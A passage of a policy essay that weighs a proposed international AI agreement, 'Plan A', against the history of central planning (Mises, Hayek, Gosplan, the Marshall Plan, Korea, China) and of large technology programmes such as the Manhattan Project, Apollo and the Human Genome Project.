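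These percentages reflect the model's assumptions, and Sytsma stresses that they are not forecasts. The model randomly sets how strongly a technological lead speeds further progress, with every value in a range equally likely, and about five-eighths of that range makes a lead self-reinforcing. Runs with a self-reinforcing lead account for 96 percent of the cases in which the gap reached 100-fold. The model also leaves out how alliances and institutions would respond.

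Its results on timing are more useful. When a lead was self-reinforcing and the follower waited until the gap was fivefold, even the strongest set of countermeasures prevented a 100-fold gap only about 12 percent of the time. Without that feedback, the same measures worked 93 percent of the time. If growth might be self-reinforcing, governments would do better to agree on its terms at the start than to wait until one of them was far ahead.

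### Whether the public has to share the gains

A deal also has to survive elections. In Plan A, AI takes over most office work within a few years of the agreement, and people who lost their wages and received nothing in return would have little reason to defend the deal. This suggests that a deal will last only if the public shares the gains. Permit fees pay for the citizen's dividend, which would give people a reason to keep the permit system.

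The claim is plausible, but "only if" is too strong. Nuclear treaties lasted for decades without paying voters anything, although they did not coincide with mass unemployment. Voters who fear AI might support a slowdown even without a dividend. A dividend could also discourage caution. Astral Codex Ten says the payment in Plan A is tied to compute, so it rises as the world produces more chips. Voters would then gain from looser compute limits, and politicians could win support by promising them.

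### Turning a temporary lead into a permanent one

Forethought's argument for including space begins with energy. Less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches Earth, so whoever could use the rest would have far more energy than everyone on Earth combined.

In Forethought's example, AI has given the United States 90 percent of world output. On Earth that lead would be temporary, because technology would eventually reach its limits and other countries would catch up. But if the United States claimed the solar system's resources while it was ahead, even just in proportion to its output, it would hold 90 percent of them for good, even after other countries matched its technology. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* warns that a single company could gain more power than the rest of the world combined in the same way.

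Forethought leaves open whether a leading country with 60 percent of output could end up with over 90 percent of the resources. That depends partly on who can reach space. Notes for a podcast by Forethought suggest that SpaceX could give the United States about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and that the country might use this to lock rivals out. The notes also list ways rivals could fight back, including jamming, hacking and strikes on launch sites. A contest over space could therefore start the kind of conflict that an AI agreement is supposed to prevent.

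Timing is the weak point, since all of this depends on technology that nobody has. According to Forethought, the officials who would negotiate seem to regard very rapid expansion into space as extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 30 years. Planners can reply that a country will accept limits more readily before it has a lead than after. That is a reason to agree early not to seize resources, but such an agreement would be much shorter than a full plan for settling space.

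### The big push

Economists argued for coordinating investments long before AI. In a 1943 article on industrialising eastern and south-eastern Europe after the war, Paul Rosenstein-Rodan set out what became known as the "big push" argument. He imagined a shoe factory that hires 20,000 unemployed people. They spend only a small part of their wages on shoes, so the factory can't sell most of what it makes, and a sensible investor never builds it. But if investors simultaneously build factories for most of the things workers buy, and hire a million people, the workers become one another's customers and the factories can cover their costs. Rosenstein-Rodan wanted someone to plan the new industries as if they were one large firm.

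In a big push, unlike in the race, an investor who knows that the others will build wants to build as well, so nobody is tempted to cheat and a credible promise is enough. Rosenstein-Rodan's big push was also meant to remedy too little investment, while Plan A tries to restrain investment that is already enormous. Without any planner asking for it, worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure reached about $410 billion a year in the third quarter of 2025, according to figures cited by Sytsma.

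The argument fits verification much better. Companies have little reason to develop monitoring devices for data centres until governments agree to use them, and governments will hesitate to sign an agreement that depends on unfinished devices. If both commit at the same time, these problems go away. But this requires only fairly narrow coordination, which doesn't extend to taxes or space.

### The case for separate plans

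The classic argument for building things in parts comes from Herbert Simon, an American scholar of organisations and decision-making. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he tells a story about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Whenever the phone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, which falls apart, and he starts again. Hora builds stable pieces of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger piece, and joins ten of the larger pieces into a watch. Each watch takes 111 of these small assemblies, according to *Chapter 8*, a set of university notes on the paper. When Hora is interrupted, he loses only the assembly he is working on.

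If the phone has a 1 percent chance of ringing as each part goes in, Hora finishes about nine in ten of the assemblies he starts, while Tempus finishes about one watch in every 23,000 attempts.

Simon called systems like Hora's watch nearly decomposable. Their parts affect one another only weakly, so a failure in one mostly stays there. For governments, this is an argument for keeping agreements separate. If a treaty on space collapsed, inspectors could go on counting chips, and negotiators could repair the space treaty without reopening everything else.

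Suppose a master plan needs three agreements, one each on AI, the economy and space, and each has a 70 percent chance of holding. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all three hold is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 percent, so the plan would probably fail even though each agreement is likely to hold.

A plan that requires all three agreements fails if any one of them does. With three separate treaties, the chance that all three survive would still be 34 percent, but the chance that at least one survives would be 97 percent.

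The planners reply that the three agreements are not independent. If the AI agreement held, both governments would have inspectors and some experience of trusting each other, which might raise the chance that each of the other two held to 90 percent. The chance that all three held would then be 57 percent. The same dependence makes separate treaties less safe than they look, because the growth gap could drive China out of the AI agreement even if the two governments had dealt with growth in a different treaty.

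Societies are also harder to divide into separate parts than watches. *Complex systems* (2011), an essay on Simon's idea, gives the example of a business lobby that influences both a government's policies and a health care system's strategy without belonging to either. The AI companies are in a similar position, since the same few firms would be subject to the training limits, pay the permit fees and perhaps launch the probes.

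For some dangers, a local failure is enough to harm everyone. Forethought discusses this problem for Plan A's nightwatchmen, the AIs that would enforce property rights in distant star systems. If they were all identical, one bug could disable them all. Different designs would avoid that, but each extra design adds another chance of a flaw, and one rogue star system might be able to destroy the others. If each design had a 1 percent chance of a fatal flaw, the chance that at least one of ten designs had such a flaw would be nearly 10 percent.

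Simon's argument therefore applies much better to some parts of a master plan than to others. If one country designs its dividend badly, the harm mostly stays there and other countries can learn from it, whereas the harm from a superintelligence that a country can't control would probably spread to other countries. This difference favours common rules for the most dangerous AI and separate national policies for income, linked only where growth threatens the balance of power.

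Forethought's suggestions fit this arrangement fairly well. Forethought proposes limits on how many chips or power stations countries build each year, and an agreement not to seize resources in space for now. One country could pledge a limit and keep to it, and the other could then do the same. If one side broke a limit, the other limits would stay in force unless the injured side retaliated by breaking them all.

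## Can an economy be redesigned from a central plan?

Governments have successfully rebuilt parts of an economy from the centre, but none has run a whole modern economy well by deciding what everyone makes and at what price. The planners who did best mostly copied existing foreign technology and left most firms to buy and sell as before. Some writers now argue that AI could do the calculations that earlier planners could not. Their argument matters for Plan A, under which governments would decide how much compute and how many robots the world may have.

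### Prices without a market

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises, in *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), argued that a socialist state couldn't tell whether it was using its resources sensibly. People might still buy food and clothes with money, but the state would own all the machines, land and raw materials, so nobody would trade them and they would have no prices. Mises used the example of a new railway. Suppose one route needs a tunnel, which takes a lot of steel and labour, while another goes around the mountain and burns more fuel every year. A private company can add up the costs of each route in money and compare them, but a state without prices has no common unit for weighing the steel and labour against the fuel.

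Money also makes comparing goods much simpler. Boboc, in *Can AI fulfil the dream of central planning?*, calculates that under barter ten goods have 45 exchange ratios and a million goods have close to 500 billion. With money, a million goods need only a million prices.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 and 1937 that a planning board could find the missing prices by trial and error. Households would choose their jobs and shop as usual. The board would announce prices for machines and materials, and managers would use the cheapest mix of inputs and expand until one more unit cost as much as it sold for. The board would then raise prices where there were shortages and lower them where goods piled up. According to Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem*, a blog post hostile to planning, Lange and his ally Abba Lerner took the idea from standard market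 theory, in which an imaginary auctioneer calls out prices until supply equals demand everywhere, and proposed that a planning board do the auctioneer's job.

This was a good answer to the claim that socialist calculation is impossible, though Lange had to accept that planners need prices. Hayek (1945) raised a different objection in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. He agreed that if someone already had all the facts about resources and preferences, the problem of finding the best use for everything would be "purely one of logic", but he argued that nobody has them. The facts are scattered among millions of people, and many concern a particular place and moment, such as a machine that stands idle on Thursdays. This became known as the knowledge problem. Hayek objected to one authority planning for everyone, not to planning as such, since every firm and household plans.

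### How a shortage of tin spreads

Hayek used tin as his example. Suppose three factories share 100 tonnes of it a month at $30,000 a tonne, and each could replace some of its tin with a more expensive material.

| Factory | Tin used each month | Amount it can replace | Cost of replacing one tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings | 20 tonnes | 10 tonnes | $32,000 |
| Cans | 40 tonnes | 20 tonnes | $35,000 |
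| Solder | 40 tonnes | 40 tonnes | $60,000 |

A mine floods and the supply falls to 80 tonnes. In a market, buyers bid up the price. Once it passes $32,000, the bearing factory replaces 10 tonnes of tin with a substitute, and at $35,000 the can factory replaces another 10. This ends the shortage, and the substitutes cost $70,000 a month more than the tin they replaced. None of the factories had to know about the flood. In Acemoglu's (2023) account of Hayek's point, users need to know only that someone else now has a more profitable use for the tin.

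A planning office that keeps the price at $30,000 learns about the shortage when factories complain about late deliveries. It doesn't know what substitutes would cost, so it may well cut every factory's supply by a fifth, which looks fair. The solder factory then has to replace 8 tonnes at $60,000 a tonne, and the total extra cost is $288,000, about four times as much. The office could ask the factories how badly they need tin, but each would gain by exaggerating.

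Lange's board would do much better. It would raise the official price in steps until it reached the same result as the market at $35,000, so Lange was right about a case this simple. But Hayek objected in a 1940 article that a board can change its prices only at intervals, and that it can't sensibly post a price for equipment built to order. Lange's managers would also have less reason than an owner to look for a cheaper alloy, because they wouldn't keep the savings.

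Prices leave things out too. The solder factory keeps its tin because it can pay, but this also means a rich toymaker might outbid a poor hospital. The price of tin also doesn't cover the harm if the mine poisons a river, unless a government taxes or limits that harm. Similarly, the price of a chip doesn't reflect the danger that someone will train an uncontrollable AI system on it, so Hayek's argument against fixing the price of tin isn't in itself an argument against limiting chips.

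### Reforms small enough to learn from

Even a planner with good information might try to change too much at once. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper distinguished "utopian" engineering, which rebuilds a whole society from a blueprint, from "piecemeal" engineering, which changes one institution at a time. His main argument was that changing everything at once makes it hard to learn from mistakes. If a government changes the schools, the banks and the farms in the same year and things go badly, nobody can tell which change was at fault. Popper also thought that a blueprint that took many years to carry out would lead to repression, because its leaders would have to silence people who complained.

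The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought officials already worked piecemeal and were right to. In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), he pointed out that no ministry can list all its goals, rank them and compare every option. Instead, officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose one and correct it later. People who disagree about ultimate values can often still agree on the next step. The policy scholar Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that small steps work only if present policy is roughly adequate and the new problem resembles the old one. Both conditions might fail for superintelligence.

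James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) explains why planners keep underestimating what they don't know. A state can govern only what it can see, so it simplifies what it governs. German foresters in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of spruce, which they could count and value easily. The first generation of trees grew very well, but the second grew badly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and the variety of species that had kept the soil healthy. Tanzania's government moved at least five million people into planned villages in the 1970s, often onto land where the villagers' knowledge of soil and rainfall no longer applied.

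Scott blamed the worst disasters on a combination of simplification, great confidence in science, an authoritarian state and a public too weak to resist. He added that large companies simplify in much the same way. Chips fit his argument less well than forests or villages do, because manufacturers make them to a standard and counting them loses little information. It is harder to get a useful count of the people whose jobs depend on those chips.

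### Soviet targets and the sums behind them

The Soviet Union came closest to planning a whole industrial economy. Its planning committee, Gosplan, drew up a "material balance" for each major product. For steel, for example, one column listed the sources, including production, imports and stocks, and the other listed the uses. If the planned uses exceeded the sources, planners had to raise production or cut somebody's allocation.

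Each correction upset other balances. Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal to make, and a tonne of coal takes a tenth of a tonne of steel for rails and machinery. Another 100 tonnes of steel then requires 50 tonnes of coal, which requires 5 more tonnes of steel, which requires 2.5 more tonnes of coal, and so on. The totals come to about 105 tonnes of steel and 53 of coal. This is easy to calculate for two products, but Gosplan eventually kept around 2,000 balances, and other agencies handled many thousands more. Its staff usually stopped after a few rounds of corrections. They closed the remaining gaps by telling factories to use less material, or by cutting supplies to industries that made consumer goods.

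The first five-year plan, which began in 1928, shows what this system could and couldn't do. These are the official figures, in millions of tonnes.

| Product | Before the plan | Target | Result in 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 35 | 75 | 64 |
| Oil | 12 | 22 | 21 |
| Pig iron | 3.3 | 10 | 6.2 |
| Steel | 4.0 | 10.4 | 5.9 |

The leadership ended the plan nine months early and announced that the country had essentially fulfilled it. Steel output had reached only 57 percent of its target, but it had risen by nearly half in less than five years. By the 1970s the Soviet Union made more steel than any other country. A central authority can produce a lot of a standard product if it cares about little else.

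Quality and variety were much harder to plan centrally. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev complained that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because their targets were set in tonnes. According to the foreword to a later edition of Mises's essay, a partisan source, the Soviet government set 22 million prices and 460,000 wage rates. Farming probably suffered most. Econlib's *Notes on Hayek's "The Use of Knowledge in Society"* mentions economists who regard agriculture as a bigger failure of central planning than manufacturing. Hayek's theory predicts this, because fields differ and the weather changes daily. American intelligence estimated that Soviet growth fell from nearly 6 percent a year in the 1950s to about 2 percent by the early 1980s.

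Not all of the harm came from ignorance. Acemoglu points out that when a famine killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as he could. Better data would have made him more effective at taking it.

### What the Marshall Plan left alone

The Marshall Plan, which Hunter-Torricke wants to repeat on a global scale, was a very different kind of plan. Between 1948 and 1952, the United States gave about $13 billion to western Europe. By 1951, the region's industrial output was more than a third higher than before the war.

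American officials asked the European governments to agree on a joint programme, but didn't set output targets for European factories or tell them whom to supply. Importers then ordered much of the food, fuel and machinery through normal trade and paid in their own currency, and their governments put the money into special funds. The United States had a say in how governments spent those funds but let them make different choices. France invested heavily in industry, for example, while Britain mostly paid off debt.

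The aid also came to less than 3 percent of the recipients' combined national income, too little to explain the recovery by itself. The economists Bradford DeLong and Barry Eichengreen concluded in the early 1990s that it mattered mainly because its conditions helped restore markets, by pushing governments to balance their budgets, lift price controls and open up trade.

The Marshall Plan is a weak precedent for a global plan to redesign the economy. Western Europe already had engineers, courts and firms experienced in running factories, and mostly needed to resume what it had been doing. Nobody has run an economy without human labour, so a Global Marshall Plan would have no earlier system to restore.

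### South Korea's heavy industries

South Korea's government directed much more. From 1973 to 1979, President Park Chung-hee promoted steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and chemicals. State-controlled banks lent to chosen companies at interest rates below inflation, and the government cut their taxes and built them industrial estates. Park wanted exports to reach $10 billion a year by the start of the 1980s, and they reached it in 1977.

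Growth alone doesn't prove that the policy worked, since Korean exports were already rising quickly. In *Manufacturing Revolutions*, the Oxford economist Nathan Lane tried to isolate the policy's effect by comparing the industries that Park targeted with other manufacturing industries before, during and after the drive. The targeted industries had followed a similar path to the others before 1973 and then grew much faster. Companies that bought their products, such as users of Korean steel, also gained. The benefits lasted after the government withdrew most of its support in 1979, so the subsidies weren't just keeping weak firms alive.

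Lane's comparison provides better evidence than earlier studies did, but it can't show whether the whole country gained. Targeted industries may have grown partly because they took credit and skilled workers from other industries. In 1993 the World Bank judged that promoting specific industries had generally failed in East Asia. By 1979 Korea had too much capacity in some kinds of heavy machinery, and the next government forced companies to merge. Park ruled as a dictator and suppressed trade unions, so workers had little say in who bore the burden.

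Exports gave Park's officials information that Gosplan never had. Shipyards had to sell to foreign buyers, who didn't care about Korean targets, so officials could quickly see when one was failing. They also knew roughly what to build, because Japan had already built it. An article published by the IMF (2025) argues more generally that central bureaucracies are good at exploiting accessible technology and catching up, while decentralised systems are better at pioneering new technology. Nobody has built superintelligence yet, so a plan for it has no earlier example to copy.

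### Chinese experiments under central goals

China's experience offers some hope that a government can combine a central goal with local trial and error. The political scientist Sebastian Heilmann calls China's method "experimentation under hierarchy". Beijing sets a broad aim and lets some provinces or cities try different ways to reach it. Officials study the results and extend successful policies to the whole country.

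Farming is the clearest case. In 1978 some villages in Anhui province secretly divided their collective land among families, who could keep what they grew above a quota. Provincial leaders protected them, other provinces copied the arrangement, and by the end of 1983 nearly all of rural China had adopted it. Grain output rose from about 305 million tonnes in 1978 to 407 million in 1984. The economist Justin Yifu Lin estimated in 1992 that the new arrangement accounted for nearly half of the growth in crop output over those years. Higher prices paid by the state and more fertiliser explain much of the rest. The government similarly opened four coastal zones, including Shenzhen, to foreign investors in 1980 and extended the policy to 14 more cities in 1984.

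In 1958 the same party had done the opposite, pushing the whole country into large communes almost at once during the Great Leap Forward. Local officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, when the real figure was about 200 million, and it collected grain based on the false reports. The famine that followed killed tens of millions of people. China was poor, authoritarian and centrally ruled in both periods, so the difference in method probably explains much of the difference in results.

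But Heilmann found that local officials, who experimented eagerly when they could profit from growth, did so much less with services such as rural health care. The system also needs central leaders who protect experiments they didn't order and admit when their own policy has failed. Failures must also stay local, as they do with land policy but probably wouldn't with superintelligence.

### Whether AI removes the knowledge problem

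The idea that better computers will make central planning work is almost as old as the debate. Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023) traces it to socialists in the 1930s. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, Lange late in life called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age" and thought an electronic computer could solve his equations in under a second. In 1962 the Soviet scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a national computer network to run the economy, but the authorities balked at the cost, equal to over a trillion dollars today. Chile tried something similar by telex in the early 1970s, until a coup ended the project. More recently, Martin Sandbu of the Financial Times suggested that AI may undermine the strongest argument against a planned economy, as APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026) reports.

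One part of the problem is computing the best allocation from known facts. Boboc cites an estimate by Lucas Engelhardt that allocating 80,000 goods among six billion people would require solving 480 trillion equations, which would take a leading supercomputer around 10.5 quintillion years. A machine ten billion times faster would still need about a billion years. But the estimate probably doesn't show that planning is computationally infeasible, because it appears to assume an exact solution by a general method. Most goods go into only a few others, and a planner could settle for an approximation, since markets don't find the perfect answer either. The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell have argued since the 1990s that such shortcuts make the calculation feasible.

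Getting the facts is harder. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, make the most careful case that AI will help. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a cafe in a chain. If only the manager can know the neighbourhood's tastes, she should own the cafe, because owning it gives her more reason to keep learning about them. If AI can record that knowledge and send it to headquarters, central control may produce more.

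In the model, λ measures how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafes, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that she could produce without headquarters. Central ownership is certain to be better if

λ > 1 + 3α.

If she could produce half the value alone, coordination has to make her effort more than 2.5 times as valuable. With N cafes, of which headquarters can follow only K, the condition becomes

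λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For 100 cafes and an α of one half, the threshold is about 15 if headquarters can follow ten cafes, and about 1.5 if AI lets it follow all 100. Central ownership can still do better below the threshold, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The result is weak evidence about planning a whole economy, because the chain buys flour and rents shops at prices that it didn't set. In one of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's examples, Walmart's headquarters decides what each store stocks, but it can learn what things are worth from rival shops and independent suppliers. If Walmart gets it wrong, customers go elsewhere. A planner for the whole economy would have no such outside check. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect local decisions to keep their advantage in periods of turbulence and innovation, and a rapid transition to advanced AI would surely be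 such a period.

Cosmos Institute, which favours decentralisation, doubts that AI can capture all tacit knowledge, which people use but can't explain. Its example is a bank manager who senses during a meeting that a borrower is in trouble. She compares his manner with how he has behaved over years of dealings, whereas any dataset would contain only what somebody had thought to record. This argument seems right about today's records but weaker as a claim about what AI can ever do. People used to describe driving as tacit knowledge too, and cars can now drive themselves.

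Preferences are different, because people have reasons to misreport them. A factory can exaggerate its need for tin to an AI planner too, perhaps with an AI's help. Robson and Tosi, in *AI and Political Economy*, argue that a planner would have to model every person's changing desires in real time, as well as every other AI and those AIs' models of one another, which they call impossible. This standard is too high, since a planner would only have to beat real markets, which don't track every desire either. Their point about other AIs is stronger, because AI makes the economy harder to predict even as it increases the planner's power to calculate.

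Acemoglu calls "AI socialism" a superficial critique of Hayek, partly because it would concentrate so much power, although Robson and Tosi name him among those who think AI might vindicate planning. He worries that a few technology companies are already centralising information, and he wants regulation to keep it dispersed.

Some facts don't exist until somebody takes a risk. Cosmos Institute recounts that Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but Sony co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. No planner could have measured public demand for a Walkman in 1978. AI could propose new products and test them, perhaps faster than people can. APG replies that someone still has to decide which experiments get money and which failures deserve a second chance. Millions of investors and customers now make those decisions separately, so their mistakes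 partly cancel out, as a single planner's would not.

AI may therefore solve the computing problem and reduce the problem of tacit knowledge, but leave the problems of honest reporting and discovery largely unsolved. That would help a government run a tax system or an electricity grid much more than it would help one redesign an economy.

### Séb Krier and the charge of central planning

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, extended this old debate to Plan A in July 2026. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes his nine objections at length. He distinguishes ordinary government strategies, which leave options open, from step-by-step plans reasoned out in advance. He thinks a step-by-step plan for something as broad as AI and the economy resembles "the worst versions of dirigiste [state-directed] central planning". He prefers trial and error by many competing institutions,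 known as polycentric governance.

The Plan A team replied that the deal creates no central planner. Companies would keep building AI, and regulators would ban only the most dangerous research. The team also objected that Krier had quoted a line about the absence of a world planner as though they regretted it, when they were describing a constraint on the plan. The team is right on both points. In the exchange below the reply, a team member added that the plan limits compute and robots through cap and trade, which he considered about as libertarian as such regulation can be.

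Under cap and trade, a government fixes the total and companies buy and sell permits within it. In the tin example, officials would let factories use 80 tonnes, and the factories willing to pay the most would get them. Applied to compute, this avoids most of the knowledge problem in dividing up the total. Officials would still have to choose the total, and they can't learn from prices how much compute is safe. A cap can still make sense, because the economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when regulators don't know companies' costs, a quantity limit works better than a tax if the harm rises steeply enough as output grows. Plan A's designers believe that the harm from AI does rise this steeply, and Krier largely disagrees.

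Krier wrote that a "cadre of elites" would cap the world's compute and robots and decide which research to allow. The team first listed this as a misrepresentation. Two days later it softened its reply and took the sentence off the list, though it still considered the wording misleading. Removing it was sensible, because officials would set the caps and ban some research, even if they published their evidence.

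Krier argues that Plan A fixes too much in advance and leaves too little room for experiment. The team answers that the plan leaves more room, because it would give the world ten more years to study AI and try out regulations, while a race would allow a few months at most. That is a strong reply for alignment research, since dozens of companies could test different methods and publish what they found. It is weaker for the deal itself, because companies would compete under one set of limits that two governments had negotiated, and the world would try only one version of the most important rule. The team calls Plan A "the polycentric, competitive version of AI governance", but nearly all the competition would be among companies rather than rule-makers.

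Krier also fears that a repressive government could use the monitoring devices in data centres and the power to shut down most training. He thinks Plan A's inspectors would look for countries that cheat, not for officials who abuse their position. The team replies that an American president can already commandeer companies and block exports of their models, and that openness would let the public watch. A reader pointed out that using those powers now takes a lot of political capital. Equipment already in place would make abuse easier, and the team doesn't really answer this. However, the rules would cover less than some critics assume. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* notes that an advanced AI chip costs about $40,000, so ordinary phones and laptops would fall outside them.

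The team agreed with some of the objections. It wished it had separated its forecasts from its recommendations more clearly, and it admitted that it doesn't much like its own proposal for a heavy tax on AI persuasion. One member accepted that more government involvement in AI is a disadvantage if governments tend to handle it badly. Krier warned that compulsory publication would weaken companies' incentive to invent better algorithms, and the team said this was intended. He also argued that a pause at GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, would have left researchers knowing far less. The team agrees, so its plan keeps raising the ceiling until 2035.

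Neither side changed its view on economics. Krier doubts that GDP will grow by 50 percent in 2032, because robots have to become reliable, legal and useful inside organisations before they can replace workers. A member of the team suspected that Krier doesn't really believe in superintelligence. A reader objected that someone can expect very capable AI and still think factories and laws will change slowly, which seems a fairer reading. If Krier is right about the delays, governments would have more time for trial and error without a deal.

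Krier makes an exception for a narrow set of risks, such as biosecurity, where he accepts precaution. In the passages quoted, he doesn't explain how trial and error would cope with an AI that people can't switch off. If superintelligence is that dangerous, his exception would seem to cover it. The Plan A team has invited competition between plans. The day after publication, Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a post on further research, asked for a large set of rival scenarios worked out in the same detail. Rival scenarios would expose more weaknesses on paper, but governments could still carry out only one global deal at a time.

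## Which centrally directed technology programmes reached their goals?

The Manhattan Project, Apollo, the Human Genome Project and Operation Warp Speed all delivered roughly what their sponsors asked for. Apollo and the genome project finished on time, and the other two ran some months late. These four are famous because they worked, so they can't show how often centrally directed programmes succeed. They are better evidence of how people chose a technical route when nobody knew which one would work.

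| Programme | Goal | In charge | Cost | Planned date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | An atomic bomb before Germany had one | US Army Corps of Engineers | $2.2 billion, against a first estimate of about $148 million | 1944 | First test in July 1945 |
| Apollo | A landing on the Moon and a safe return | NASA | $19.4 billion | End of 1969 | Landing in July 1969 |
| Human Genome Project | The full sequence of human DNA | US health institutes and energy department, with partners in five other countries | $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, against a planned $3 billion | 2005 | About 92 percent of the sequence by April 2003 |
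| Operation Warp Speed | 300 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine | US health and defence departments | About $18 billion by late 2020 | January 2021 | First doses in December 2020, 300 million by spring 2021 |

The costs of the first two programmes come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*.

### Several routes to a bomb

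In 1942 the main difficulty in building an atomic bomb was getting the fuel. A bomb needs either uranium-235, which makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium, or plutonium, which a reactor makes out of ordinary uranium. Nobody had a useful amount of either. Scientists had proposed three ways to separate uranium-235 and two kinds of reactor for plutonium. In May the project's scientific leaders couldn't tell which would be quickest, so they recommended developing all five.

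General Leslie Groves took over in September, and within months he and his advisers had dropped one method, the centrifuge. They built huge plants for the most promising of the others before anyone had shown that the plants would work. No uranium method was good enough alone, and by 1945 engineers were running three in sequence. Thermal diffusion, a late addition, enriched the uranium to just under 1 percent, gaseous diffusion took it further, and an electromagnetic plant raised it above 80 percent. If Groves had chosen only one method in 1942, he might well have had no uranium bomb in 1945. Pursuing several was expensive, since the uranium plants and the rest of the site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took more than half of the project's money.

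Plutonium caused a worse problem. The Los Alamos laboratory had planned to fire one piece of plutonium into another down a gun barrel. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's group measured the first reactor-made samples and found that they contained too much plutonium-240, whose atoms split spontaneously. The chain reaction would have started before the pieces met, and the bomb would have fizzled. In July the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, gave up the plutonium gun, and within weeks he had reorganised the laboratory around implosion, in which shaped explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. A test of the implosion design succeeded in the New Mexico desert a year later.

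Oppenheimer could change course so fast because Segrè's measurement left little room for dispute and one person had the authority to reassign the staff. He also had an alternative in implosion, which Seth Neddermeyer had been working on with a small group since 1943, when most of his colleagues thought it unlikely to work.

The project's leaders were much worse at questioning whether it should continue. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had good evidence that Germany had no bomb. One scientist, Joseph Rotblat, left on grounds of conscience, but the work continued. Hardly anyone outside the project was in a position to object. Groves wrote that the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting the sites, and the Congressional Research Service says congressional leaders approved essentially a blank cheque in February 1944. Serious attempts at international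 control began only after the bombs existed.

### Apollo's fixed date and open route

President Kennedy told Congress in May 1961 that the United States should land a man on the Moon and return him safely before the decade was out. He didn't say how, and NASA took more than a year to decide.

The simplest idea was to send one large spacecraft straight to the Moon's surface and back, which required a rocket bigger than any NASA was building. Wernher von Braun's rocket engineers preferred to launch the craft in two parts and join them in Earth orbit. John Houbolt, an engineer at a NASA research centre in Virginia, argued for lunar-orbit rendezvous. The main ship would stay in lunar orbit with the fuel for the trip home, while a light lander took two astronauts down and back up. Because the heavy ship never had to land on the Moon, the mission would fit on a single Saturn V rocket.

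The danger was that the lander had to find the main ship and dock with it a quarter of a million miles from help, and in 1961 nobody had joined two spacecraft. Houbolt got little support, and he bypassed his superiors and wrote to one of NASA's top officials. Von Braun changed his mind and backed the plan in June 1962, and NASA announced the choice in July, although Kennedy's science adviser still objected. NASA then used its two-man Gemini flights to practise docking, the riskiest step in the plan, near the Earth. Astronauts first docked with another craft in March 1966, three years before a crew's lives depended on it at the Moon.

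Apollo also survived a fire that killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967. NASA spent more than a year and a half redesigning the capsule before flying a crew in it, and the schedule and budget had enough slack to absorb this. By most accounts, NASA's staff had estimated the cost at $10 to $12 billion, and the agency's head, James Webb, raised the figure to about $20 billion before he presented it.

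NASA's budget rose from $744 million in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, or 4.4 percent of federal spending, according to Kantor and Whalley's *Moonshot* (2023). That share fell to 1.9 percent by 1970 and stayed between 0.75 and 1 percent from 1975. NASA cancelled three planned landings, and the last crew left the Moon in December 1972. Apollo's official goals had also included American pre-eminence in space and learning to work on the Moon, but Congress had been paying to beat the Soviet Union. Once NASA had done that, the other goals weren't enough to sustain the funding.

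### A public genome project with a private rival

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA in fifteen years. About twenty laboratories in six countries did the work, so the project needed rules for sharing data. In 1996 the leading laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to put any stretch longer than about 1,000 letters online, if possible within 24 hours. No laboratory could then withhold its data or patent a gene before others had seen it.

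The laboratories divided the genome into large pieces whose positions they knew, broke up each piece, read the fragments and reassembled them. This method was slow but reliable. In 1998 the biologist Craig Venter founded a company, Celera, that would skip the mapping, break up the whole genome at once and use computers to reassemble it. He promised to finish by 2001 for around $300 million. Within months the public project moved its completion date forward from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft sooner. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000.

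Competition clearly sped up the public project, but the race was uneven because Celera could download the public data every day while restricting access to its own. Researchers still disagree about how well Celera's method would have worked without the public data. The economist Heidi Williams later found 20 to 30 percent less follow-on research and product development on genes that Celera had sequenced first than on genes that were public from the start, even though Celera's restrictions lasted two years at most. This is strong evidence for the Bermuda rules and some support for Plan A's case for open AI research, although a published training method is easier to turn into a dangerous machine than a published gene sequence.

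The leaders of the Human Genome Project declared it finished in 2003 with about 8 percent of the genome unsequenced, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't read. They had been open about the gaps, which another group filled in 2022.

### Buying vaccines before anyone knew they worked

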